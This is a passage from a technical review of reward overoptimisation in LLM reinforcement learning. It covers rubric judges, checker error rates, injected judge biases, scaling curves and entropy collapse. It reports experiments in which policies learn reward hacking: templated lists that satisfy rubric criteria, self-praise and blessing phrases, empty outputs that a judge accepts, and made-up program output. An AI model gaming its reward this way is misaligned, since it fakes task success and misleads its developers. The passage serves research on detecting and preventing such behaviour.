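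The base model is much more recent than those in most of the experiments above, but the evidence is weak. The experiment has only three conditions, and three numbers will be in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The penalty in the later reinforcement learning stage also increased with the earlier DPO penalty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

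The damage score also has problems. It counts only positive gaps, but the gap was negative for most of training. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that accuracy had risen more than the proxy reward, each relative to its starting value. In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap reached −3 million, most likely because rescaling divided by a starting value close to zero. The paper doesn't report the accuracy curves, so readers can't check whether the model got worse at maths.

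The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty reduces the policy's entropy and pushes its responses away from the reward models' data. But the three versions had almost identical entropy before reinforcement learning, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious one wrote responses slightly closer to that data. The paper's derivation also implies that a stronger penalty should raise entropy. The reward models did disagree more about the cautious versions, which might be worth following up. A convincing test would use the same penalty in the second stage for every version, repeat each run several times, and report accuracy directly.

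## Experiments with AI judges and with checkers that make mistakes

The experiments in the previous section mostly used learned reward models as proxies. Training with AI judges or checkers can also continue past the point where it helps, although many of their errors do little harm. The main experiments below come from unreviewed 2026 preprints and use policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

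### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and science questions. A cheap model, GPT-4o mini, marked each response against a rubric and supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, the policy also answered questions from a separate benchmark, which were marked by both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score is the gold reward. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for these tests.

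The medical benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the training judge's score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The gold score then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5 per cent near step 200 and fell to about 46 per cent by step 600.

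Almost all of the training judge's errors were false acceptances. At step 600 on HealthBench-Hard, it accepted 87.7 per cent of the criteria, and the gold judge rejected nearly half of those. The reverse disagreement occurred on only 2.5 per cent of criteria. Responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a habit that satisfies one can earn reward on a large share of prompts.

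A fixed bias in either judge can't explain these curves. Suppose the gold judge scores every response 10 points too low. The correct scores at steps 240 and 600 would then be about 41 and 38 instead of 31 and 28, but the decline would be just as large. Likewise, if the training judge scored every response too high by a constant amount, its whole curve would be higher but have the same shape.

A bias that changes with the policy is harder to rule out. If the gold judge penalizes templated lists more than physicians would, its scores would fall as the policy wrote more of them, even if the answers remained just as useful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but cite the breakdown by criterion and the templated responses as evidence against it. But the breakdown depends on the same gold judge, so scores from physicians would be more convincing.

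A gold judge can also score responses too highly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that got undeservedly high scores from the gold judge as well.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random share of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the criteria that remained, but still used the full rubric for tests.

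Before GRPO rescales the scores, random removal shrinks every response's average lead over its group by the same proportion, but some leads become noisier than others. Suppose one response leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion worth 10, and another leads by 10 because it does better on ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both leads average 5 points. The first lead is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Training should therefore reinforce a broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

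The table shows the average gold score (%) over steps 400 to 600, after the runs without dropout had peaked.

| Model size | Benchmark | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
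| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains on ResearchQA are fairly convincing, because they appear at every size and both dropout rates. The medical gains are much less certain. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. That model averaged 26.2 on HealthBench-Hard in one run and 23.1 in the other, so the 3-point gain in the table disappears in the repeat.

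Dropout also slowed the decline without preventing it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16.4 points on ResearchQA after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout, and finished at about 53 per cent. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5 per cent. Dropout doesn't require a gold judge, which is needed to find the peak, but a developer who has one gains far more by stopping there.

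Some rubrics state the same requirement several times. If three criteria repeat it, dropping half the criteria independently removes all three only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, the requirement still earns reward. Yang and colleagues so also tried dropping similar criteria together. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain comes from the setting they ran twice, and in the earlier pair of runs independent dropping scored 1.1 points higher. Putting more weight on the criteria on which responses differed most led to a lower gold score than ordinary training.

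Training with a better judge addresses the judge's own errors more directly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Gupta and Joshi report that in that team's medical runs, the share of newly credited criteria that the weak judge had wrongly accepted grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training, while the strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges comparing answers without a rubric preferred the base model to the policy trained with the strong judge on 78.4 per cent of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded desirable content and much less often penalised anything undesirable.

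### Adding a known bias to a judge

An ordinary AI judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to the judge. The training reward is

reward = clean score + α × b

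An ordinary judge gives the clean score by marking the response against the rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The main experiments used an α of 0.5. The four features tested were particular words, a particular layout, phrases that bless the reader, and praise of the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice.

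In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The table gives the onset, determined by a rule described in a later section, and two measurements explained below.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
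| VerInstruct | layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | blessings | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | layout | none | – | – |

The odds ratio measures how the feature is associated with success at the real task, which Wang and colleagues define as a clean score above 0.5. Suppose 30 per cent of successful responses have the feature and 20 per cent of unsuccessful ones do. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses. The researchers calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any run.

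Within each dataset, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces whatever made a response good, it also reinforces the response's other features, so a feature common in good responses spreads even before its bonus has much effect. This order would occur in both datasets by chance about one time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The relationship also held when they changed the size of the bonus.

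The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is to begin with, and that probably matters too. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited biases involved behaviour that was very rare on those tasks, and that longer training might have uncovered them. So a run that ends without exploitation doesn't prove that the judge is safe for further training.

When exploitation begins is a poor predictor of how quickly it then spreads. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 per cent over the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the layout bias on VerInstruct. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it managed the layout 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent, so the layout was probably harder to learn.

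Self-praise had the latest onset on both datasets, yet it left the lowest scores. Training without an added bias raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. The other two biases on HealthBench removed much of the gain from training, but the model still scored slightly higher than before training.

These results come from one small model, and the added bonus is large. The clean score also comes from an AI judge, so it still contains that judge's biases.

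### Measuring a checker's mistakes

Checkers give a simpler reward, which makes their errors easier to describe. The rate of false positives, or wrong acceptances, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The rate of false negatives, or wrong rejections, is the share of right answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi combine the two rates in a standard statistic called Youden's index:

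J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Suppose a checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, so that J = 0.7. If the policy gets 60 per cent of problems right, the checker accepts 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52 per cent of its answers. If training raises accuracy to 70 per cent, the checker accepts 59 per cent. Accuracy has risen by 10 points and the reward by 7, which is J times as much. In general,

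average reward = false-positive rate + J × accuracy

Comparing responses within a group removes the first term, because it is the same for all of them. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. When J is zero, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the reward contains no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

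Real checkers vary widely on this measure. Gupta and Joshi cite tests on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. In these tests, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones, which gives J ≈ 0.50. Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Unit tests often accept faulty code, but tests written by a language model tend to reject correct code.

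The calculation with J assumes that errors are random, meaning every wrong answer is equally likely to pass and every right answer is equally likely to fail. A systematic error depends on something in the response, such as its format, so the policy can learn to trigger it or avoid it. The error rates then change during training, and a J measured at the start can be badly misleading.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

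Across the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50 per cent of questions, which reduced J to zero, the model learned nothing.

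Random errors can still do lasting damage. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the same researchers reversed only 30 per cent of rewards, even though J was 0.4. False positives also did more harm than false negatives in code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues. With J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with no added errors.

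A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. In the exp(r / β) formula from the first section, random errors replace the reward r with J × r (plus a constant that cancels), so the penalty is effectively 1/J times as strong. With J = 0.2, it is five times as strong, and the policy settles much closer to the reference policy. Longer training wouldn't recover the loss, but a weaker penalty might.

One well-known result doesn't fit the analysis with J. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping amplified a useful way of reasoning that the Qwen model already had. Another is that the benchmark was in the model's training data, which would explain why it could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems when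 given only the first 60 per cent of each. In either case, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

False positives that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an AI judge tended to accept stock phrases that introduce an argument, and eventually 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase with no answer after it. In another, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a policy finds an exploit can depend partly on luck.

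(These studies use "collapse" for any severe fall in true reward. When the proxy reward stays high, as it did here, the first section's term is overoptimisation.)

A policy can't always exploit systematic false positives. Some programming tests accepted wrong solutions, which inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems didn't change, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently had no general way to produce them.

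There are many studies, but most are similar. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results depend on one random seed or one combination of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi also base their main distinction, between random and systematic errors, on a single controlled study.

### A controlled test with arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could add specific errors to the checker and still measure the models' true accuracy. With the exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20 per cent to about 90 per cent.

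| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random wrong acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, usually similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing a polite opening word | Accuracy levels off too low |
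| Accepts any response containing the name of a programming language | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

In both of the last two rows, one word guarantees acceptance, but the results were very different. Gupta and Joshi report a final pass rate of 64.3 per cent with the polite word and 0.6 per cent with the programming language, compared with 85.6 per cent for the exact checker. The gap arose because the policy rewarded for the polite word opened politely and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while the policy rewarded for naming the programming language wrote a program, could not run it, and made up the output.

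Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. In the group of four from the first section, one response is correct and the true advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 ≈ 0.58. If the trigger appears only in two wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

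To test the idea, they repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because rewarding them reinforced a way of answering that was usually wrong. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, because once nearly every response contained the phrase, nearly all of them passed and the policy had nothing more to learn from. Rare phrases could still spread along with correct answers if their conditional advantage was positive, but tended to disappear if it was negative.

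This agrees well with CHERRL, where the features most associated with success spread earliest and the one least associated with it did the most harm. The match is only partial, because self-praise eventually spread in CHERRL, while rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded in the arithmetic experiment.

The trigger's payoff also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which they attribute to its conditional advantage being too low. When a trigger often fails, many responses that contain it get no reward, so training reinforces it less. The result covers one trigger on one task, so it doesn't show that unreliable triggers are safe in general.

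The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. The version that accepted nearly right answers accepted them on both sides of the correct value. When Egashira and colleagues halved this range, accepting answers on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

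False negatives were much less harmful, even when they were extremely frequent. The checker that rejected English answers initially rejected almost every correct response. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to cause errors in the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every answer on some topic, the policy can't work around the error, so it can't learn that topic.

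Using the exact checker on some of the steps helped. When it was used once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, which gave no learning signal, so the policy learned from the steps that used the exact checker.

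### When accuracy falls as reward rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for this in a simplified model of training. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume no false negatives, so accuracy is p(1 − q). Accuracy falls while reward rises if

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

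and p is still growing. The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses become wrong more often, and the right side is the accuracy gained from more acceptances. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward improves by 20 points, but accuracy drops from 54 to 48 per cent.

Their analysis also explains how exploitation can accelerate. Wrong responses that the checker accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted responses, so they influence the next update more as that share grows. An update that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour these accepted errors or work against them. If it works against them strongly enough, their share falls even though the checker keeps rewarding them.

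Moya and colleagues also prove that, without extra information about correctness, a developer can't tell from the training record whether accepted answers are wrong. The developer therefore has to get that information elsewhere, for example by testing the checker before training.

### Auditing a checker before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested such an audit on a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's level of authorisation. The language model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that is enough to determine the decision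 but would not be if any one of them were removed.

The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites. Suppose three features settle a decision and the explanation cites those three plus five others. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 3/8, so it scores about 0.55. An explanation that cites only the three deciding features scores 1. A faulty checker that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient gives both explanations full marks.

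For the audit, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality, some of them padded or incomplete, for 60 requests. They measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each checker was optimistic, scoring explanations above their true reward on average, or pessimistic. The audit requires no training and no policy.

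They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each checker. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Checker | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Rewards the right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
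| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats some similar features as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The AI judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training rules.)

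Arunkumar and colleagues identify four outcomes. The sufficiency and recall checkers score too generously and do not penalize padding, so the policy learned to cite more and more features. At the end of the first run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score was 0.940 and the true reward was 0.667. The checker that rewarded only the right decision soon gave every response full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. Random misreading weakened the learning signal. The remaining checkers' errors rarely changed which explanation scored higher and did little or no harm.

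Misreading rates of 15 and 30 per cent did more than dilute the reward, because those runs ended below the starting model and about as low as the padded ones. The checker reads ten features per explanation, so at a 15 per cent rate it misreads at least one feature in about 80 per cent of explanations. Whether random errors merely slow learning evidently depends on how many there are and where they enter the reward.

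The researchers also fitted a formula for the damage, defined as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact checker:

damage ≈ k × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The constant k was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a learning signal on 60 per cent of steps, the formula predicts damage of 0.22 for an optimistic checker and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. It also accounts for the checker with the highest selection error, which didn't do the most damage because it hardly trained the policy. A short pilot run can be used to estimate how often there will be a learning signal. But the researchers fitted the formula to runs they had already completed, so its close fit is not a successful prediction.

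The audit can find only the flaws that its test explanations reveal. It exposed the sufficiency checker because the researchers had included padded explanations. If they had not thought of padding, the checker might have looked much safer, just as the proxy in the three-response example looked accurate when response C was rare. An audit also requires the true reward for every test explanation, which is easy to calculate here but expensive to obtain for medical advice.

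To check which findings held up, the researchers rewrote the training program for different hardware and ran eight more configurations, some with a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. Training on the sufficiency checker did damage in all ten new runs that used it, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. For the same selection error, optimistic checkers again did more damage than pessimistic ones. The ratio was 3.2, compared with 2.3 originally, although the interval for the new estimate runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

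The size of the damage didn't replicate. The damage from the sufficiency checker was 0.218 in the original runs but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones, and the constants in the formula fell to less than a third of their original values. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained weights, numerical precision and the amount of training, but none accounted for the difference. In one repeated run, the checker that rewarded only the right decision did as much damage as the sufficiency checker, so a run with almost no learning signal can still do harm.

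Training on 14 real sets of access rules was inconclusive because the task was too easy. Even the exact checker gave no learning signal on 85 of 150 steps, and no checker did measurable damage. The audit still ranked the checkers much as before.

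## Long training runs in which the checker is accurate

A policy can't gain much by fooling a checker that is almost always right. Mathematics problems with known answers come close to this, so a higher reward on them nearly always means more correct answers, and overoptimisation is a minor concern. Further training can still stop helping or break down. It can also make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve without enabling it to solve new ones.

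### How the gains flatten

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how accuracy grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, going through it many times, and held out 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. Its average pass rate R after C GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

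R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. After 10,000 GPU-hours it has made half the total gain, and its pass rate is 40 per cent. After 30,000 it has made 75 per cent of the gain and its pass rate is 50 per cent, and after 90,000 it has made 90 per cent of the gain and its pass rate is 56 per cent. The first tripling of compute added 10 points and the second added 6. With a steepness of 2, the model would have made 90 per cent of the gain after 30,000 GPU-hours and almost 99 per cent after 90,000.

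The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run followed that curve closely, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000. In three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by no more than 0.015.

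These predictions were easier than they sound, because the data used for the fit already showed most of the flattening. The longest run had a fitted midpoint of 10,909 hours and a steepness of 1.70, so by the formula the policy had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted the shorter runs up to 8,000 hours and extended the curves to 16,000. Those runs had typically made about 90 per cent of their gain by 8,000 hours.

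Predicting the ceiling from a run that is still improving is much harder. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the ceiling can't be identified reliably until a run is long enough to approach it. Under the formula, runs with very different ceilings can have nearly the same early gains. Suppose two runs have a steepness of 1, but one will eventually gain 40 points and has its midpoint at 10,000 hours, while the other will gain 80 points and has its midpoint at 20,000. After 1,000 hours they will have gained 3.6 and 3.8 points, a difference that ordinary measurement noise would hide. After 100,000 hours they will have gained 36 and 67.

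Most of Shen and colleagues' own runs were too short for them to estimate a ceiling on the score, so they fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line describes the gains well enough, but it can't show where they will level off.

The choice of formula matters for the same reason. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. The error rate fell as a power of compute:

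log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + a constant

If k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the error rate by about a fifth. The fit had an R² above 0.99 and also held for Llama 3 models. Larger models had a higher k, although the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters.

This formula has no ceiling below 100 per cent. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law on their longest run. Fitted to the first 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 100 per cent, far above the level the run was approaching. It gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the flat part of the curve. Tan and colleagues' runs mostly cover the steep part, where a power law and a sigmoid can look alike, so their results don't contradict the sigmoid. But a developer who extended the power law would expect gains that further training might not produce.

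### Ceilings that depend on the method

A plateau doesn't mean that the model has reached its limit. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, much of it on comparing methods, and found that different methods level off at different heights. These are some of their fitted values:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
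| Longer responses (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer responses and larger batches both slowed learning at first but raised the performance that training could eventually reach. Someone comparing the methods after 3,000 hours would therefore choose the wrong one for a long run. The larger model exceeded the smaller model's final performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

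One of the largest differences came from reducing rounding error. The software that generates responses and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the mismatch distorts the updates. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer more precisely in both programs, the ceiling of an early version of their method rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who saw the original run level off at 0.52 could easily have concluded that the model had nothing more to learn.

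The ceiling also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. Shen and colleagues studied this in chess, where it was feasible to vary both the earlier training and the reinforcement learning. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters first to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise.

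Models that predicted human moves better also did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had been trained on more games improved faster. A fixed compute budget is therefore best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In a projection from the fitted trends, the share of compute best spent on reinforcement learning grew from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths showed the same two relationships, but it is far too small to settle how the largest developers should divide their budgets.

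Those developers have quickly increased their reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar one between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. These figures don't show how much of each model's improvement came from the extra training. The sigmoid doesn't show this either, because it holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

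### When the problems run out

The first section explained that a group of responses with identical rewards teaches the policy nothing in GRPO. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and draws a group of g independent responses, the probability that the group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^g − (1 − p)^g

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts has a 99 per cent chance of containing both successes and failures when p is 0.5, but 57 per cent when p is 0.9 and only 8 per cent when p is 0.99. As the policy masters its training problems, more of the computation goes to groups in which every attempt succeeds, which produce no update. Problems that are far too hard also produce no update, because every attempt fails. The policy can then stop improving even though it could still learn from other problems.

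Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RLVE* on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained until it stopped improving. It had received more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in maths, code, logic, science and instruction following. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points. About 1,100 GPU-hours on new problems raised it by 3.37 points, more than twenty times as much per GPU-hour.

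The new problems came from 400 small programs, which Zeng and colleagues call environments. Each generates problems of a particular type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. The problems start easy, and the program adds a harder level whenever the model gets at least 90 per cent of the hardest current problems right. Once the range of levels grows too wide, the program drops the easiest.

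The two runs differed in more than the difficulty of their problems. The new problems were also of different kinds, and the original model's developers had carried out the continued run on the old problems, so the training set-ups may not have matched exactly. Other experiments in *RLVE* separate some of these factors. When a 7-billion-parameter model practised sorting only very easy lists, the share of problems with mixed results fell to zero and learning stopped. With a very wide range of difficulty, the model kept learning, but inefficiently, because few problems were at the right level. Adjusting the difficulty kept the share of useful problems highest.

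The variety of training problems also mattered. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Performance improved with each increase. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on one lacked variety rather than data.

Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the policy saw each maths problem. Repeating problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, while repeating them 100 times led to overfitting. So a moderately small set of problems can support a lot of training, as long as the policy still fails on some of them. Once it rarely fails, more repetition achieves little. Khatri and colleagues found that permanently dropping any problem the policy solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised the ceiling on performance.

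### Why entropy falls

A run can also stall because the policy's responses are no longer varied enough for it to keep learning. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

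Their explanation is that reinforcing a token that was already likely concentrates probability on it and lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely token spreads probability out and raises entropy. The effects are reversed for tokens in unsuccessful responses. Xu and colleagues estimated each token's effect on entropy and found that the decreases clearly outweighed the increases during the first 50 steps.

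They then rescaled the two kinds of update so that their estimated effects cancelled. If the decreases in a batch total 3 units and the increases total 1, the method halves the decreases and multiplies the increases by 1.5, so both come to 1.5 units. They report steadier entropy and better results on six maths benchmarks. The effects cancel only approximately, because the estimate treats each token's probability as if the model could adjust it separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

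Entropy may tend to fall even when every response gets the same reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* considers this case for a policy that repeatedly trains on its own samples. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose either of two answers. In a small batch, one answer will usually appear more often by chance, and the update might move the probabilities to 60 and 40 per cent. Each answer is equally likely to gain, so its expected probability stays at 50 per cent, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats whichever one gains. Later batches start from the new probabilities, so these drops in entropy tend to accumulate.

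The paper proves that expected entropy declines in this way under a condition on the shape of the entropy function along each update, though individual steps can still raise entropy. In actual reinforcement learning, rewards also differ between responses, so the proof covers only one contribution to the decline. Still, it suggests that very long training needs some active method of preserving variety in the model's responses, even with a perfect checker.

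Falling entropy isn't always a problem, though. It fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, including runs that kept improving for tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Their small-batch and large-batch runs had almost identical entropy at each step, but the large-batch run did much better on outside benchmarks. A policy that has learned the right method for a problem should try other methods less often. Entropy collapse is harmful when the policy narrows to a few methods before it has found the better ones.

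### Runs that got worse

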